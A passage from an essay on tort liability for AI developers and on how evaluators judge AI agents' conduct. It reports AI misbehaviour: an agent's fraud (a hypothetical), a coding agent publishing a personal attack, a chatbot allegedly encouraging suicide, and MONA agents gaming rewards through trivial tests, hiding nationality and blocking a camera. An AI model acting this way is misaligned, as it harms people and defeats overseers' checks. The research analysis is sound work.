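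Strict liability also raises a preliminary question. American courts impose it on activities they class as abnormally dangerous, and normally only for physical harm, so a claim for stolen money would again face difficulty. In an online reply to a critic, Weil says the key issue is whether training or deploying advanced AI creates a highly significant risk even when developers take reasonable care. To decide that, a court needs some idea of what reasonable care is and how much risk remains when developers take it, which is much of what it would need to know in a negligence case. But it can decide the question once for a whole class of models, and later victims benefit from the answer. The activity must also be uncommon. Weil thinks advanced AI meets this requirement because it takes enormous computing power, while Ramakrishnan expects that position to become harder to maintain as more developers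 acquire dangerous capabilities.

If the law does protect the phishing victim under either rule, the dispute between Weil and Ramakrishnan is about the last two rows of the table.

### Weil's case for strict liability

Weil argues that courts ask narrow questions about care. When the driver of an SUV hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether he was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether he should have bought a lighter car. Weil expects courts to ask whether AI developers used well-established safety practices and alignment techniques (methods for making a model behave as its developer intends), but not whether it was reasonable to build such a system at all, given how little anyone knows about controlling it. The decision to develop a model is a choice about activity level, which negligence is known to regulate poorly.

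In *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil adds that some failures come from emergent behaviour that current science can neither predict nor prevent. If no known test or training method would have stopped the agent from committing fraud, the phishing victim cannot name a precaution the developer failed to take, however large a risk the developer ran.

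A victim who finds a precaution the developer omitted may still be unable to prove that the omission caused the loss. Suppose fraud by the agent would do an expected 100 of harm. The developer skipped a test that cost 10 and had a 40% chance of exposing the problem, which the developer would then have fixed. The test would have removed 40 of expected harm for 10, so skipping it was a breach. But the victim has to show that the test would more probably than not have prevented the fraud, and its chance of doing so was only 40%. The developer therefore pays nothing and has no reason to run the test next time. Weil argues in another manuscript that causation will be hard to prove because nobody can trace it through the inside of an opaque AI model.

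Under strict liability, the victim has to show only that the agent committed the fraud. Because the developer expects to pay for all the harm, it compares 10 with 40 and runs the test. It also has a reason to look for precautions that nobody has discovered yet and that no court could have required.

Weil thinks that disagreement about AI risk strengthens the argument for strict liability. Some researchers believe advanced AI could soon cause a catastrophe, while others think such fears are overblown. A court applying the Hand formula would have to take a position on this, because the formula depends on the probability of harm. A court applying strict liability can wait until injuries occur and make the developer pay for them. That works for identity theft, but much less well for a disaster that would bankrupt the developer.

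### What a court can judge from outside the model

Ramakrishnan argues that a developer can be negligent in releasing a model, not only in how it tests and trains it. In 2014, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. An English judge made the same point in 1951 about a cricket ground, remarking that if nobody can play there without creating a substantial risk, nobody should play there. Courts sometimes refuse to consider such arguments, especially about ordinary activities like driving, but Ramakrishnan doubts that they would refuse in a case about releasing a dangerous AI system. Under standard jury instructions, jurors consider only what a reasonably careful person would have done, without separating how carefully someone did an activity from whether or how much they did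 it.

He also searched for a lawsuit in which an AI developer argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent, and found none. The developers all claimed to have taken reasonable precautions. This is some evidence against Weil, though the defendants may have avoided the argument because a developer who admits to releasing a system it could not control risks punitive damages. Yao notes that a recent California statute also prevents defendants from relying on an AI system's autonomy as a defence in itself.

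The phishing victim may not need to name a missing test. But if he argues that the developer should not have released the model, the court has to weigh all the model's risks against all its benefits. A drug too harmful for anyone is an easy case because it has almost no benefits to weigh. A general-purpose agent that helps many users and defrauds a few strangers is much harder, and a jury may be no better at weighing its risks and benefits than at calculating x*.

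Other critics of negligence worry about the model itself, a vast array of numbers that nobody can read the way an engineer reads ordinary code. Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin, writing about self-driving cars, predicted that arguments about blame would become expensive inquiries into obscure engineering failures. Ramakrishnan replies that courts already judge carmakers by their policies, release decisions and the fatality rates of their cars. Courts also judge employers by how they train and supervise staff, without needing a theory of how the brain works. A court can similarly ask what a developer tested, what it learned and why it went ahead.

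Accident rates are more useful for cars than for general-purpose models. Ramakrishnan imagines an AI assistant that runs a house and burns it down, and asks what its error rate should be compared with. There is no obvious group of humans who do the same job, and no principled way to decide which other AI systems belong in the comparison. He uses the example against proposals to judge whether the AI itself was negligent, but the same problem limits what a court can learn about the developer from statistics. Abraham and Sharkey (2026) argue in *Untangling AI Liability* that different uses of AI and different harms call for different liability rules. They may be right, partly because good comparisons are available for some uses and not for others.

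Without useful accident rates, the court has to rely on records of the developer's decisions. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) finds that many AI laboratories reveal too little about their testing and safety measures for outsiders to check safety claims or establish liability. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary of model legislation from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, makes this a main argument for strict liability, because victims cannot prove negligence if they cannot see the evidence. American plaintiffs can obtain a defendant's internal documents through the courts, which makes negligence easier to prove than this argument suggests, but they also need experts to explain the documents. Ramakrishnan concedes that such experts may be hard to find, because many independent specialists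 used to work for the leading developers or depend on them for access to models.

### Inferring breach from a malfunction

Ramakrishnan's solution is to let a clear malfunction count as evidence of breach, as *res ipsa loquitur* does for a falling barrel. In the weaker version, the victim can reach a jury by proving what the model did, and the jury may find the developer negligent without further evidence. In the stronger version, the jury must find the developer negligent unless the developer shows that it took reasonable care. The court still has to decide whether the developer was careful, but the developer, which has the documents and the engineers, now has to supply the proof.

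He suggests several ways to define a malfunction. A model might malfunction when it does something that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a human did it, when it violates clear public expectations of safety, or when it acts against its developer's specific intentions. A phishing campaign is a malfunction under any of these definitions.

The definition based on the developer's intentions could cover too much. Geistfeld (2026) raises this problem for product liability in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*. A conventional safety device that meets its specifications has not malfunctioned, even if a passenger is hurt. Developers typically express an AI safety measure as a goal, such as not crashing or filtering out harmful content, so every crash and every harmful sentence departs from what the developer intended. If each departure triggers strict liability, the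 law imposes what Geistfeld calls a "perfection tax" on attempts to make systems safer. Under Ramakrishnan's proposal, the developer could still escape liability by proving it took care, so the burden would be smaller.

Ramakrishnan's inference also depends on the factual question that divides him from Weil. He reasons that an egregious malfunction strongly suggests that the developer either missed a precaution that would have revealed the danger or knew of the danger and released the model anyway. If Weil is right about emergent behaviour, a third possibility is that the developer did everything anyone knew how to do. The more often careful developers produce fraudulent agents, the weaker the evidence such an agent provides that its developer was careless. A jury could then find breach only by deciding that nobody should have released such a model, which would again require weighing the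 model's benefits against its risks.

### Two questions about cause

Ramakrishnan's answer on the skipped test is that courts often relax the rules of causation when breach is plain. When a manufacturer fails to warn of a danger, for example, many courts presume that the user would have heeded the warning. Guido Calabresi, by then a federal judge, went further in a 1998 case. He held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it. Under that approach, the phishing victim wins even though the test would probably have missed the problem.

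In an earlier case, a crewman fell overboard, and the ship's captain did not go back for him after learning that nobody had seen him for more than five hours. Nobody could show that a search would have saved him, but the court made the shipowner pay in full. A court that does this knows it may be awarding damages for harm that care would not have prevented. In the example of the test, 60 of the 100 harms would have happened anyway.

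Ramakrishnan then uses the point to argue against strict liability. Suppose criminals attack a power grid using an AI model, and it is unclear whether they needed it. A judge who has heard that the developer was reckless may let a weak case on causation go to the jury. Under strict liability the developer's recklessness is officially irrelevant, so the judge has less reason to be generous and might dismiss the claim. Ramakrishnan admits this is speculative and thinks judges might quietly consider fault anyway.

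He and Weil are partly discussing different questions, namely whether the AI caused the harm and whether the developer's carelessness did. In the phishing case, the AI's role is clear but the effect of the carelessness is not, so strict liability removes the difficult question. In the grid attack, the AI's role is itself in doubt. A court would still have to decide that question under strict liability, and may not have the evidence of fault that would have helped the victim prove the AI's role.

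Developers can also influence how easily harm can be traced to them. A company can run a model on its own servers and log each use, or it can publish the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, for anyone to download. If criminals use a downloaded copy, their victims will struggle to show which model was involved. Publishing the weights therefore lowers q, the fraction of the harm that the developer expects to pay for. Ramakrishnan points out that developers gain from the less traceable release under both rules, but that under negligence a developer who chooses it without good reason may be in breach for that choice alone.

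### What the parties contest in *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine was a teenager who died by suicide after an OpenAI chatbot allegedly encouraged him. His family's complaint, filed in a California court in August 2025, alleges that OpenAI brought forward the launch of the model, GPT-4o, to beat a Google product by one day, squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week, and overruled safety staff who wanted more time. In its answer that November, OpenAI said that it had tested the model thoroughly, including on users' mental health, that the model had passed, and that it had built in safeguards. It also alleged that Raine had already been mentally ill.

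The arguments about care concern schedules, test results and who overruled whom, which are the kind of facts Ramakrishnan expects courts to use. Neither side's account of them requires anyone to explain the model's internal calculations. But if the family relies on the shortened testing, it faces the difficulty Weil describes, because it has to show that longer testing would have changed what the chatbot told the son. Under the malfunction doctrine, it could instead rely on the conversation as evidence of breach.

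Under strict liability, the dispute over testing would not affect whether OpenAI must pay, but it would still affect how much. Punitive damages, as Ramakrishnan points out, depend on how badly the defendant behaved, and in practice so do awards for pain and suffering. Strict liability would therefore save a court less work than the simple model implies. The allegation of earlier illness would matter as much as it does under negligence, because it bears on whether the chatbot caused the death.

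A similar case got somewhat further in 2025, when a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss a claim against Character Technologies, the maker of a companion chatbot. The judge treated the chatbot as a product, which allowed claims for product liability as well as negligence. The company and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle that case and four related ones, so no jury decided what the developer should have done.

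### Benefits that the developer does not capture

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that a developer pays for all the harm its model does but receives only part of the benefit. This objection is not about proof. His example is a model that answers questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. Most people who ask will use the answer sensibly, but a few may use it to hurt themselves.

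Suppose answering these questions is worth 100 a year in total, of which the developer earns 30, and the answers lead to 60 of expected harm. The model should answer, because the benefit exceeds the harm by 40. Under strict liability the developer earns 30 and pays 60, so it makes the model refuse. A court could measure every harm perfectly and still produce the wrong result, because nobody has measured the 70 that went to other people. This problem could not arise in the lane, because the courier received the whole value of his trip.

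Under negligence, the developer can provide the answers and owe nothing if the court recognises that they are justified. To do so, the court must know that their benefit of 100 exceeds their harm of 60, but the benefit is spread among people who will never appear in court. Ramakrishnan recommends that judges use cruder tools, such as ruling that developers owe no duty in a whole category of cases. This avoids the calculation in each lawsuit, but somebody still has to judge the category, and he accepts that courts may get it wrong.

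If the total benefit is only 50, strict liability gives the better result. The model should refuse because the harm of 60 exceeds the benefit, and a developer who earns 30 but must pay 60 will make it refuse. A court that looked only at how carefully the developer had worded the answers would find no breach, and the developer would keep its 30 while society lost 10. Measuring harm alone is therefore most misleading when developers earn a small share of the value they create. Nobody has a good estimate of that share, which probably differs between a medical assistant and a tool for writing advertisements.

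Weil replies that fears of lost innovation are overstated, because a technology as valuable as AI will attract investment even if developers pay for its harms. Steel is useful too, and steelmakers still pay for their pollution. Ramakrishnan points to vaccines, where liability probably drove some manufacturers out of the market or reduced their output. He also worries less about AI as a whole than about particular decisions, such as whether to offer a chatbot to the public or only to businesses, and how readily it should discuss medicines.

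Shavell and Weil would both keep strict liability and subsidise activities that benefit others. A general grant does not solve the problem in the example. If the government gives the developer 70 for building models, answering questions about doses still brings in 30 and costs 60, so the developer takes the grant and the model still refuses. Only a payment of more than 30 for answering these questions changes the decision. The government would need much the same information about benefits to set that payment as a negligence court would need, and it would need it for every type of answer a model can give.

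If strict liability applied only to abnormally dangerous capabilities, courts would not have to answer the questions about medicine, but they would have to decide which capabilities are abnormally dangerous. Ramakrishnan compares a model that can attack a power grid on its own with one that finds flaws in sophisticated software and one that finds flaws in simple software. They differ only in how much harm each is likely to do and how good the reasons are for releasing it. Finding flaws also helps defenders repair their systems. To draw the line sensibly, a court would have to make much of the same comparison that negligence requires.

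### Laws that move the burden

Legislators can change what a victim has to prove without adopting pure negligence or pure strict liability. Weil helped design Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which had not been enacted when he defended it in June 2025. Under the bill, the victim would have to prove that the AI system's conduct would be a tort if a human had engaged in it, and that neither the user nor any company that had modified the system intended that conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. The developer would then be liable, however careful it had been.

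The phishing victim would probably win. The tort of fraud protects people against financial loss, so it would not matter that the developer owed no duty in negligence. Many torts require a certain state of mind, which could be a problem because many people doubt that AI systems have mental states. The bill addresses this with a presumption. If a jury would infer from similar conduct that a human had intended to deceive, it would infer the same about the AI, unless the developer rebutted the inference.

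Weil calls this strict liability, but the court would still have to judge conduct, though the AI's instead of the developer's. That is simple for fraud but much harder for carelessness. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that wrongly tells a user that a mushroom is edible. If the model made the answer up, it might count as negligent. If it relied on a faulty database that its developer had supplied, the court would have to ask whether the model should have trusted its developer. If the model had behaved reasonably, the victim would have no claim under the bill, even if the developer had been careless about the database, and would have to sue for ordinary negligence instead.

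The condition about users can also be hard to satisfy. Yao describes a February 2026 report that a coding agent published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its contribution. The agent's operator had reportedly given it broad freedom to respond to other programmers and write a blog, and had not read the post before it appeared. A victim suing the developer under the Rhode Island bill would have to show that the operator could not reasonably have foreseen the attack, so the court would have to decide what a reasonable person would expect of an unsupervised agent.

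The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, published in July 2026, is a model bill, so it has no force unless a legislature adopts some version of it. It would classify the development and release of the most capable AI models as abnormally dangerous, so courts would not have to decide that question. Developers would be strictly liable for catastrophic harm, and could not argue in defense that the model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly. Catastrophic harm means at least 100 deaths, substantial injury to at least 500 people, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

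An ordinary phishing victim would get nothing under this bill. It counts deaths and injuries together over twelve months across all of a developer's models, so many small incidents could in principle qualify. But a family that had lost one person would have to prove that the developer's models had also caused at least 99 other deaths. If those were suicides, each might involve the same dispute about earlier illness as in *Raine*. A court would no longer have to decide whether the developer had taken enough care, but except after a single large disaster, it would have to make a very demanding measurement of harm instead. The bill also targets losses that few developers could pay in full, where the threat of damages influences them least.

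The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A claimant must prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. The directive also helps victims obtain and use evidence. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

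Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary use, or that the product did not meet mandatory safety requirements. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The manufacturer can rebut all these presumptions. The malfunction presumption resembles Ramakrishnan's proposal but is harder on developers, because they would have to show that the product was not defective, not just that they had been careful.

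The phishing victim would again have difficulty recovering his stolen money, because the directive covers injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data, but not purely financial loss. He would have to rely on other national law. The directive also keeps a defence for manufacturers who can show that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may restrict it within limits. That defence could cover the failures that Weil describes as beyond current science. To apply it, a court would have to establish what experts could have known about the model before it caused any harm.

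## Judging an AI system by its conduct

A court hearing a claim against an AI developer judges the people who built and released the system, whereas an evaluator judges the system's own actions, sometimes before they have had any effect. Suppose an AI customer-service agent proposes to refund 100 to a customer whose parcel never arrived, without checking the customer's identity. To decide whether that is acceptable, the evaluator has to know which actions the agent could take, what each would probably lead to, and what the agent knew.

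Suppose an identity check costs 1 in staff and customer time, a refund to an impostor loses 100, and 2% of people who ask for refunds are impostors whom the check would catch. Skipping the check saves 1 and adds 2 of expected loss, so an agent that skips it is careless under the test courts apply to a single untaken precaution. But if the customer has just logged in with a password and a code from his phone, the chance of an impostor may be only 0.2%. The check would then prevent 0.2 of expected loss, which is less than it costs. The agent does the same thing in both cases, so an evaluator who looks only at the action cannot tell which refund is careless. If the identity service is down, the agent can only pay without a check or make the customer wait.

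An evaluator can usually find out what an agent knew more easily than a court can find out what a courier knew, because the transcript contains every message and document the agent received during the task. But the transcript leaves out what the model learned in training, and the reasons a model writes down may not be the ones that produced its action. The 2% and the 0.2% are as hard to find as their equivalents in a negligence case.

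### Approval before anything has happened

An evaluator who approves an AI system's actions in advance is more like a licensing authority than a court hearing a negligence case. The court judges a courier only after he has crushed a bicycle and the owner has sued, while the licensing authority must decide on every applicant, including the great majority who would never have hurt anyone.

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compared making people pay for harm afterwards with controlling what they do beforehand. Liability has the advantage when the people engaged in an activity know more about its risks and benefits than a regulator does. It also costs less to run when accidents are rare, because nobody has to investigate cases where no harm occurred. Regulation has the advantage when injurers could not pay for the harm or would probably not be sued. An AI agent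 has no money of its own, so damages can influence it only through its developer or user, which favours control in advance. However, when the agent understands the task better than its evaluator, that difference in knowledge favours liability.

In the lane example, negligence suits against careful couriers cost at most 15 per courier each year. If a courier uses the lane 250 times a year, an inspector who approved every trip would have to charge no more than 0.06 a trip to match that cost. No human inspector could charge so little, but an AI judge (a model acting as the evaluator) might be cheap enough.

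In a second article from the same year, on the joint use of liability and regulation, Shavell considered a regulator who cannot tell how dangerous each person's activity is. The regulator has to set one standard for everybody, which is too strict for some people and too lenient for others. Shavell found that combining liability and regulation can be best, with the regulatory standard set lower than it would be without liability.

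An evaluator who approves actions in advance also lacks two kinds of help that a court gets. An accident draws attention to the conduct that preceded it, and the plaintiff then names the precaution that the defendant should have taken. An evaluator reviewing a proposed refund has to work out alone whether a precaution is missing, and in most cases none is.

Even a low false-alarm rate is a problem when faults are rare. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) tested AI judges on 400 simulated customer-service runs, 100 of them faultless and 300 containing one deliberate mistake. The best judge caught 86% of the faulty runs and raised no false alarms. But because it was tested on only 100 faultless runs, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%.

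Suppose it is that high, and that 5% of the runs in a real service are faulty. Among 1,000 runs, the judge flags about 43 of the 50 faulty ones and 34 of the 950 sound ones, so only 56% of its flags are right. If the same judge reviewed the malpractice claims that Studdert and colleagues studied, 62% of which involved an error, 97% of its flags would be right. A court can seem more accurate than a licensing authority simply because its cases usually follow an accident and have been screened by lawyers, so more of them involve a fault.

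Advance approval protects the evaluator from hindsight, because the result doesn't exist yet. Training is also less demanding than licensing, because the evaluator grades only a sample of actions and the system applies what it learns to actions that nobody grades. But if the evaluator regularly gives high grades to something worthless, the system will learn to produce more of it. Researchers call this reward hacking, meaning behaviour that earns a high reward in a way the designers would not have wanted.

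### Who grades the steps

In process supervision, an evaluator grades each step an AI takes on the way to a result, so somebody has to decide what a good step is. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues (2023) had people read an OpenAI model's solutions to competition mathematics problems and mark each step as correct, incorrect or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. The researchers then trained a second model, called a process reward model, to predict these marks so that it could grade new solutions by itself.

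Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) report in *FindTheFlaws* that a system built using 800,000 step labels solved 78% of the test problems. The system generated many solutions to each problem and picked the one whose steps the process reward model rated highest.

Mathematics is a favourable subject because a step usually either follows from the earlier ones or does not. Recchia and colleagues ask whether the method will work as well in medicine or law, where errors are less clear-cut, and note that accurately labelling errors in long arguments is slow and expensive. Most researchers studying AI oversight have therefore tested whether a judge correctly accepts or rejects a whole solution, but not whether the judge found the real flaw. A judge can reject a bad solution because of a step that was correct, and a system trained on that grade would learn to avoid the wrong thing.

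Labelling an agent's steps takes more work, because an agent acts as well as writes. *ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025) has 485 tasks that require several tools, such as a web search followed by a calculation. A model proposed a plan and then took one step at a time. A human annotator marked each step correct if it was a reasonable action towards the answer, and otherwise rewrote it before the model continued, so that later steps did not build on the mistake.

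The project produced 1,731 step labels, only about three and a half per task. The researchers inspected every example, reviewed them all again with three trusted annotators, then rechecked the tasks on which four leading models had all disagreed with the official answer. The annotators could apply the word "reasonable", which negligence law also relies on, only because they could use the same tools and do the tasks themselves.

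Developers have tried to replace human labellers with computation. In the usual method, a program has a model complete a half-finished solution many times, then scores the latest step by the share of completions that reach the right answer. If six of eight do, the step scores 0.75. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, object that this takes a great deal of computing and that a step can be wrong even though the right answer is still reachable from it. A mistake gets a high score if the model tends to notice it two lines later, while a sound first step towards a proof gets a low score if the model can't finish the proof. The score therefore measures the consequences of a step rather than the conduct itself, and it depends on the ability of the model that completes the solution.

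### Why DeepSeek gave up step-level rewards

While developing R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried and abandoned process reward models, which grade each step of a model's reasoning. Its paper on R1 gives three reasons. First, it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to determine whether an intermediate step is correct. Labelling by machine may not give satisfactory results, and labelling by hand is too slow to expand. Third, using a model to grade steps invites reward hacking, and retraining the grader to keep up takes more resources and complicates the process. DeepSeek found process reward models useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but not useful enough in large-scale training to justify the extra computation.

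Judging a step is hard for the same reason that courts find it hard to judge breach. Defining a step is hard for courts too, since their answer can depend on whether they consider folding the mirrors by itself or together with getting out of the van. Reward hacking has no close equivalent in the courier's case, because the courier does not practise against the same judge thousands of times.

DeepSeek's account is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment would be, because it describes what one company tried and found unsatisfactory. DeepSeek also warns against concluding that the approach cannot work.

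### Learning what a good step is from results

Fan and colleagues trained a small language model to judge the steps of a solution without giving it any labelled steps. The model reads a problem and a proposed solution, writes out its reasoning, marks each step as valid or invalid, and predicts whether the final answer is right. It receives a reward of 1 if that prediction is correct and 0 if it is not, whether or not its marks on the steps are correct.

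The method relies on the fact that checking the steps is often the best way to predict the result. In one example, the problem is to compute 0 raised to an enormous power. The proposed solution applies the rule that any positive number raised to the power 0 is 1, and so gives the answer as 1. A judge that detects the swapped base and exponent will correctly predict that the answer is wrong. Training then reinforces the reasoning behind the prediction, including the check.

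The judge was trained on 3,200 solutions and tested on ProcessBench, a set of mathematical solutions in which a judge must find the first wrong step or say that there is none. A judge scores high only if it both finds errors and recognizes correct solutions. This judge's score rose from 60.3 before training to 85.2 afterwards, higher than every other trained judge in the comparison, including some trained on human labels of individual steps.

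The judge improved much less at choosing answers. When it picked the best of eight solutions to a problem, its average accuracy rose only from 72.8% to 73.3%, while a perfect chooser would have scored 78.1%. The untrained model could probably already identify final answers that looked right, so learning to locate the errors in the others helped it little.

Fan and colleagues also derive a condition for the method to work. Let D be whether the final answer is right, Y which steps are right, Z the judge's written reasoning, and R what the judge has grasped before it starts to reason. If the judge mispredicts the result with probability P, then

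I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H(P) − H(D | Y, R).

The left side is how much the reasoning reveals about the steps. Each H on the right is uncertainty in bits, where a question with two equally likely answers has one bit. H(D | R) is the uncertainty about the result before the judge reasons, H(P) is the uncertainty that corresponds to the judge's remaining error rate, and H(D | Y, R) is the uncertainty left for someone who knows which steps are right.

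Suppose right and wrong answers initially seem equally likely, and the judge ends up wrong 11% of the time, which leaves at most half a bit of uncertainty about the result. If the steps completely determine the result, the reasoning must contain at least half a bit of information about the steps. If knowing the steps still leaves half a bit of uncertainty about the result, the guaranteed minimum falls to zero. The judge may still have learned something about the steps, but predicting results well no longer proves it.

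Work by agents is closer to the second case. The refund agent that skips the identity check usually still reaches the right result, because most customers are genuine, so training on results alone does little to teach a judge to look for the missing check. On a test of agents' steps, training raised the same judge's accuracy at finding the first error only from 43.7% to 49.1%. On the mathematics problems, one weaker model kept getting better at predicting the result while getting worse at judging the steps. Fan and colleagues suggest that the model had found a shortcut for recognising wrong solutions without locating the mistake.

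Training of this kind requires someone to know which of the 3,200 answers were right, but not what a good step looks like.

### Approving actions for their expected usefulness

Judging a system is harder when it can influence the evidence the evaluator relies on. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes a training method for this problem called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

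Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts a system to choose actions that maximise the sum

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where r₁ is the reward for the present action, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards for later ones, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. An early action therefore gets credit for whatever it makes possible, even if nobody understands why it worked. Under MONA, the system maximises only

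r + a,

where r is the immediate reward and a is the approval, the evaluator's estimate of how much the action will help later. The system can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways the evaluator expects to be useful. The approval can come from people, a formula, another AI model or a long research project. It must not come from observing what the action led to.

In one experiment, a Google Gemini model received programming problems in plain English. It first wrote ten tests, each giving an input and the output a correct program should produce, and then wrote the program. Another model graded the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The program's reward depended mainly on how many of the first model's tests it passed.

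With ordinary training, the agent learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same answer, and then a poor program that passed them. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on separate, thorough tests. With MONA, the agent received the same grades, but the reward for the program no longer counted towards writing the tests. Its measured reward was lower, but its programs did much better on the separate tests. Farquhar and colleagues ran each method ten times.

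The evaluator in this experiment never had to recognise the trick, and its grades for the tests were incomplete because they ignored coverage. A court that ignored an important part of care would give people no reason to attend to it, but the agent still wrote reasonable tests because it had no incentive to write bad ones. The setting was artificial, however, because the model was already good at programming and the researchers instructed it to act as a bad programmer so that training could improve it.

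MONA loses its protection if approval depends on results. In another experiment, an agent rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality perfectly predicted the right decision. When the researchers approved each rewrite according to how well a fixed copy of the model then decided the loan, the agent learned to convey nationality through the rewrite's tone. This form of approval resembles scoring a mathematical step by having a model complete the solution, and it rewards whatever leads to a good result, whether or not it is permitted.

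Farquhar and colleagues tested how accurate the approval has to be in a simple simulation, where an agent pushes a box into a hole monitored by a camera. The agent can get the reward twice by blocking the camera with one box. They added random errors to the approval and found that when it was very poor, the agent needed some credit for later rewards to do the task at all. With too much credit, it learned to block the camera. There was still a safe range in between, but a developer would have to know roughly where it was.

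MONA also does not prevent single-step tricks, such as writing a program that contains the expected answers to the tests. It penalises good ideas that the evaluator does not understand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts at first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. An evaluator who approved only moves he expected to work would have rejected it. Farquhar and colleagues accept this drawback, and did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, which they thought had limited potential for harm.

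### Rules, rubrics and past decisions

Courts often rely on statute and custom instead of working out due care from scratch, and evaluators likewise use written rules. The agents in Mohammadi's simulated service desk had to verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy and confirm that the customer was eligible before paying a refund. A program checked whether they followed eight rules about matters such as the sequence of these steps and the amount of the refund. It caught every example of four kinds of mistake, but it missed every case where an agent looked up the order a second time instead of reading the policy, and every case where an agent added an invented promise to the final reply.

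Mohammadi then tried a rule that required the agent to use the tools in a fixed sequence. It caught all 50 cases in which the agent had not read the policy, and raised no false alarms on the faultless runs, which all followed the same script. On runs of an actual AI agent, however, it flagged 27 of the 47 that had broken none of the original rules. Some of the 27 may have contained real mistakes, but the rule probably flagged most of them because the agent had done the job in a different order.

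A rubric, a set of written criteria that a judge interprets, is more flexible than a fixed rule. Mohammadi gave an AI judge the full record of each run and told it to check every step. It flagged all 200 mistakes that left the final reply unchanged, including refunds without an eligibility check, and none of the 100 faultless runs. But it tended not to check the reply itself. Some replies contained an invented promise, taken from a set of four sentences. The judge flagged one of these sentences every time it appeared, but the other three in only one of 42 cases. A smaller model with the same instructions caught nearly every mistake but also flagged every faultless run, so its catches don't show that it could tell faulty runs from faultless ones.

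The invented promises are examples of fluent but wrong steps that pass. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reviews earlier research with other examples. AI judges may overlook a logical error if the final result is right, and they tend to prefer longer answers. Invented references and elaborate formatting sway both human and AI judges. All of these features make work look careful, whether or not it is.

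An organisation can also show its AI judge how it decided similar requests in the past. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with refund and claim requests in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*. In one request, a customer wants a refund on a computer game because an update has removed an advertised feature. The customer bought the game nine days earlier and has played it for three hours. The policy guarantees refunds only for less than two hours of play and leaves other cases to discretion. Without past cases, an AI judge approved the request in one of six attempts. It approved none when it saw three similar cases marked "deny", and all six when the researchers changed those marks to "approve" and changed nothing else.

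Across 65 close requests under nine public policies, changing the marks in this way raised approval by about 42 percentage points. The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. With the marks removed, the judge approved the new request 26 points less often when the past cases clearly deserved approval than when they deserved denial, perhaps because the request looked weak by comparison. The drop was about the same for requests that human reviewers would have approved as for those they would have denied, so it was not a useful correction.

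Yao and colleagues chose requests that their main judge, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, had decided inconsistently without past cases. But the marks also affected decisions that had been consistent. A second model, GPT-5.6 Luna, decided 45 of the requests the same way in all six attempts without past cases, and changing the marks still raised its approval of those requests by about 27 points. Past decisions can make an AI judge more consistent, but it will repeat any mistakes in them.

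### When the judge knows how things turned out

An evaluator who examines a finished run often knows the outcome, and people who know the outcome judge decisions more harshly when they ended badly. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, supervisors rated trainee doctors' diagnostic decisions 5.25 out of 10 on average after a bad outcome and 6.26 after a good one, although the cases differed only in their final sentence.

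In *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) repeated an earlier human experiment on four AI models of the time. Each model read a story about somebody taking a risk and estimated how likely harm was. It then read that the story had ended either harmlessly or badly, estimated the probability again, and rated how reckless, negligent, blameworthy and deserving of punishment the person had been.

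For three of the models, GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2, a bad ending changed every answer, and by more than it had changed people's. Each effect is the difference between the average answers divided by how widely the answers varied. The largest effect among people was 0.83, while these models' effects ranged from 1.43 to 5.97. Part of the gap arises because a model gives nearly the same answer each time, which makes the divisor smaller. For the fourth model, Gemini Pro, the bad ending changed only the probability estimates, but only 28 of its 100 responses were usable.

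Estimating the risk before learning the outcome did not stop the models from being biased by it. Seeing both outcomes side by side reduced the bias in some of them. GPT-4 then rated negligence the same in both cases, though it still assigned more blame after the bad outcome. Claude 2.1 still rated negligence very differently, and the outcome's effect on Llama 2 grew. All four models are now far out of date, so the experiment shows that AI judges can have this bias but not how strong it is in current ones.

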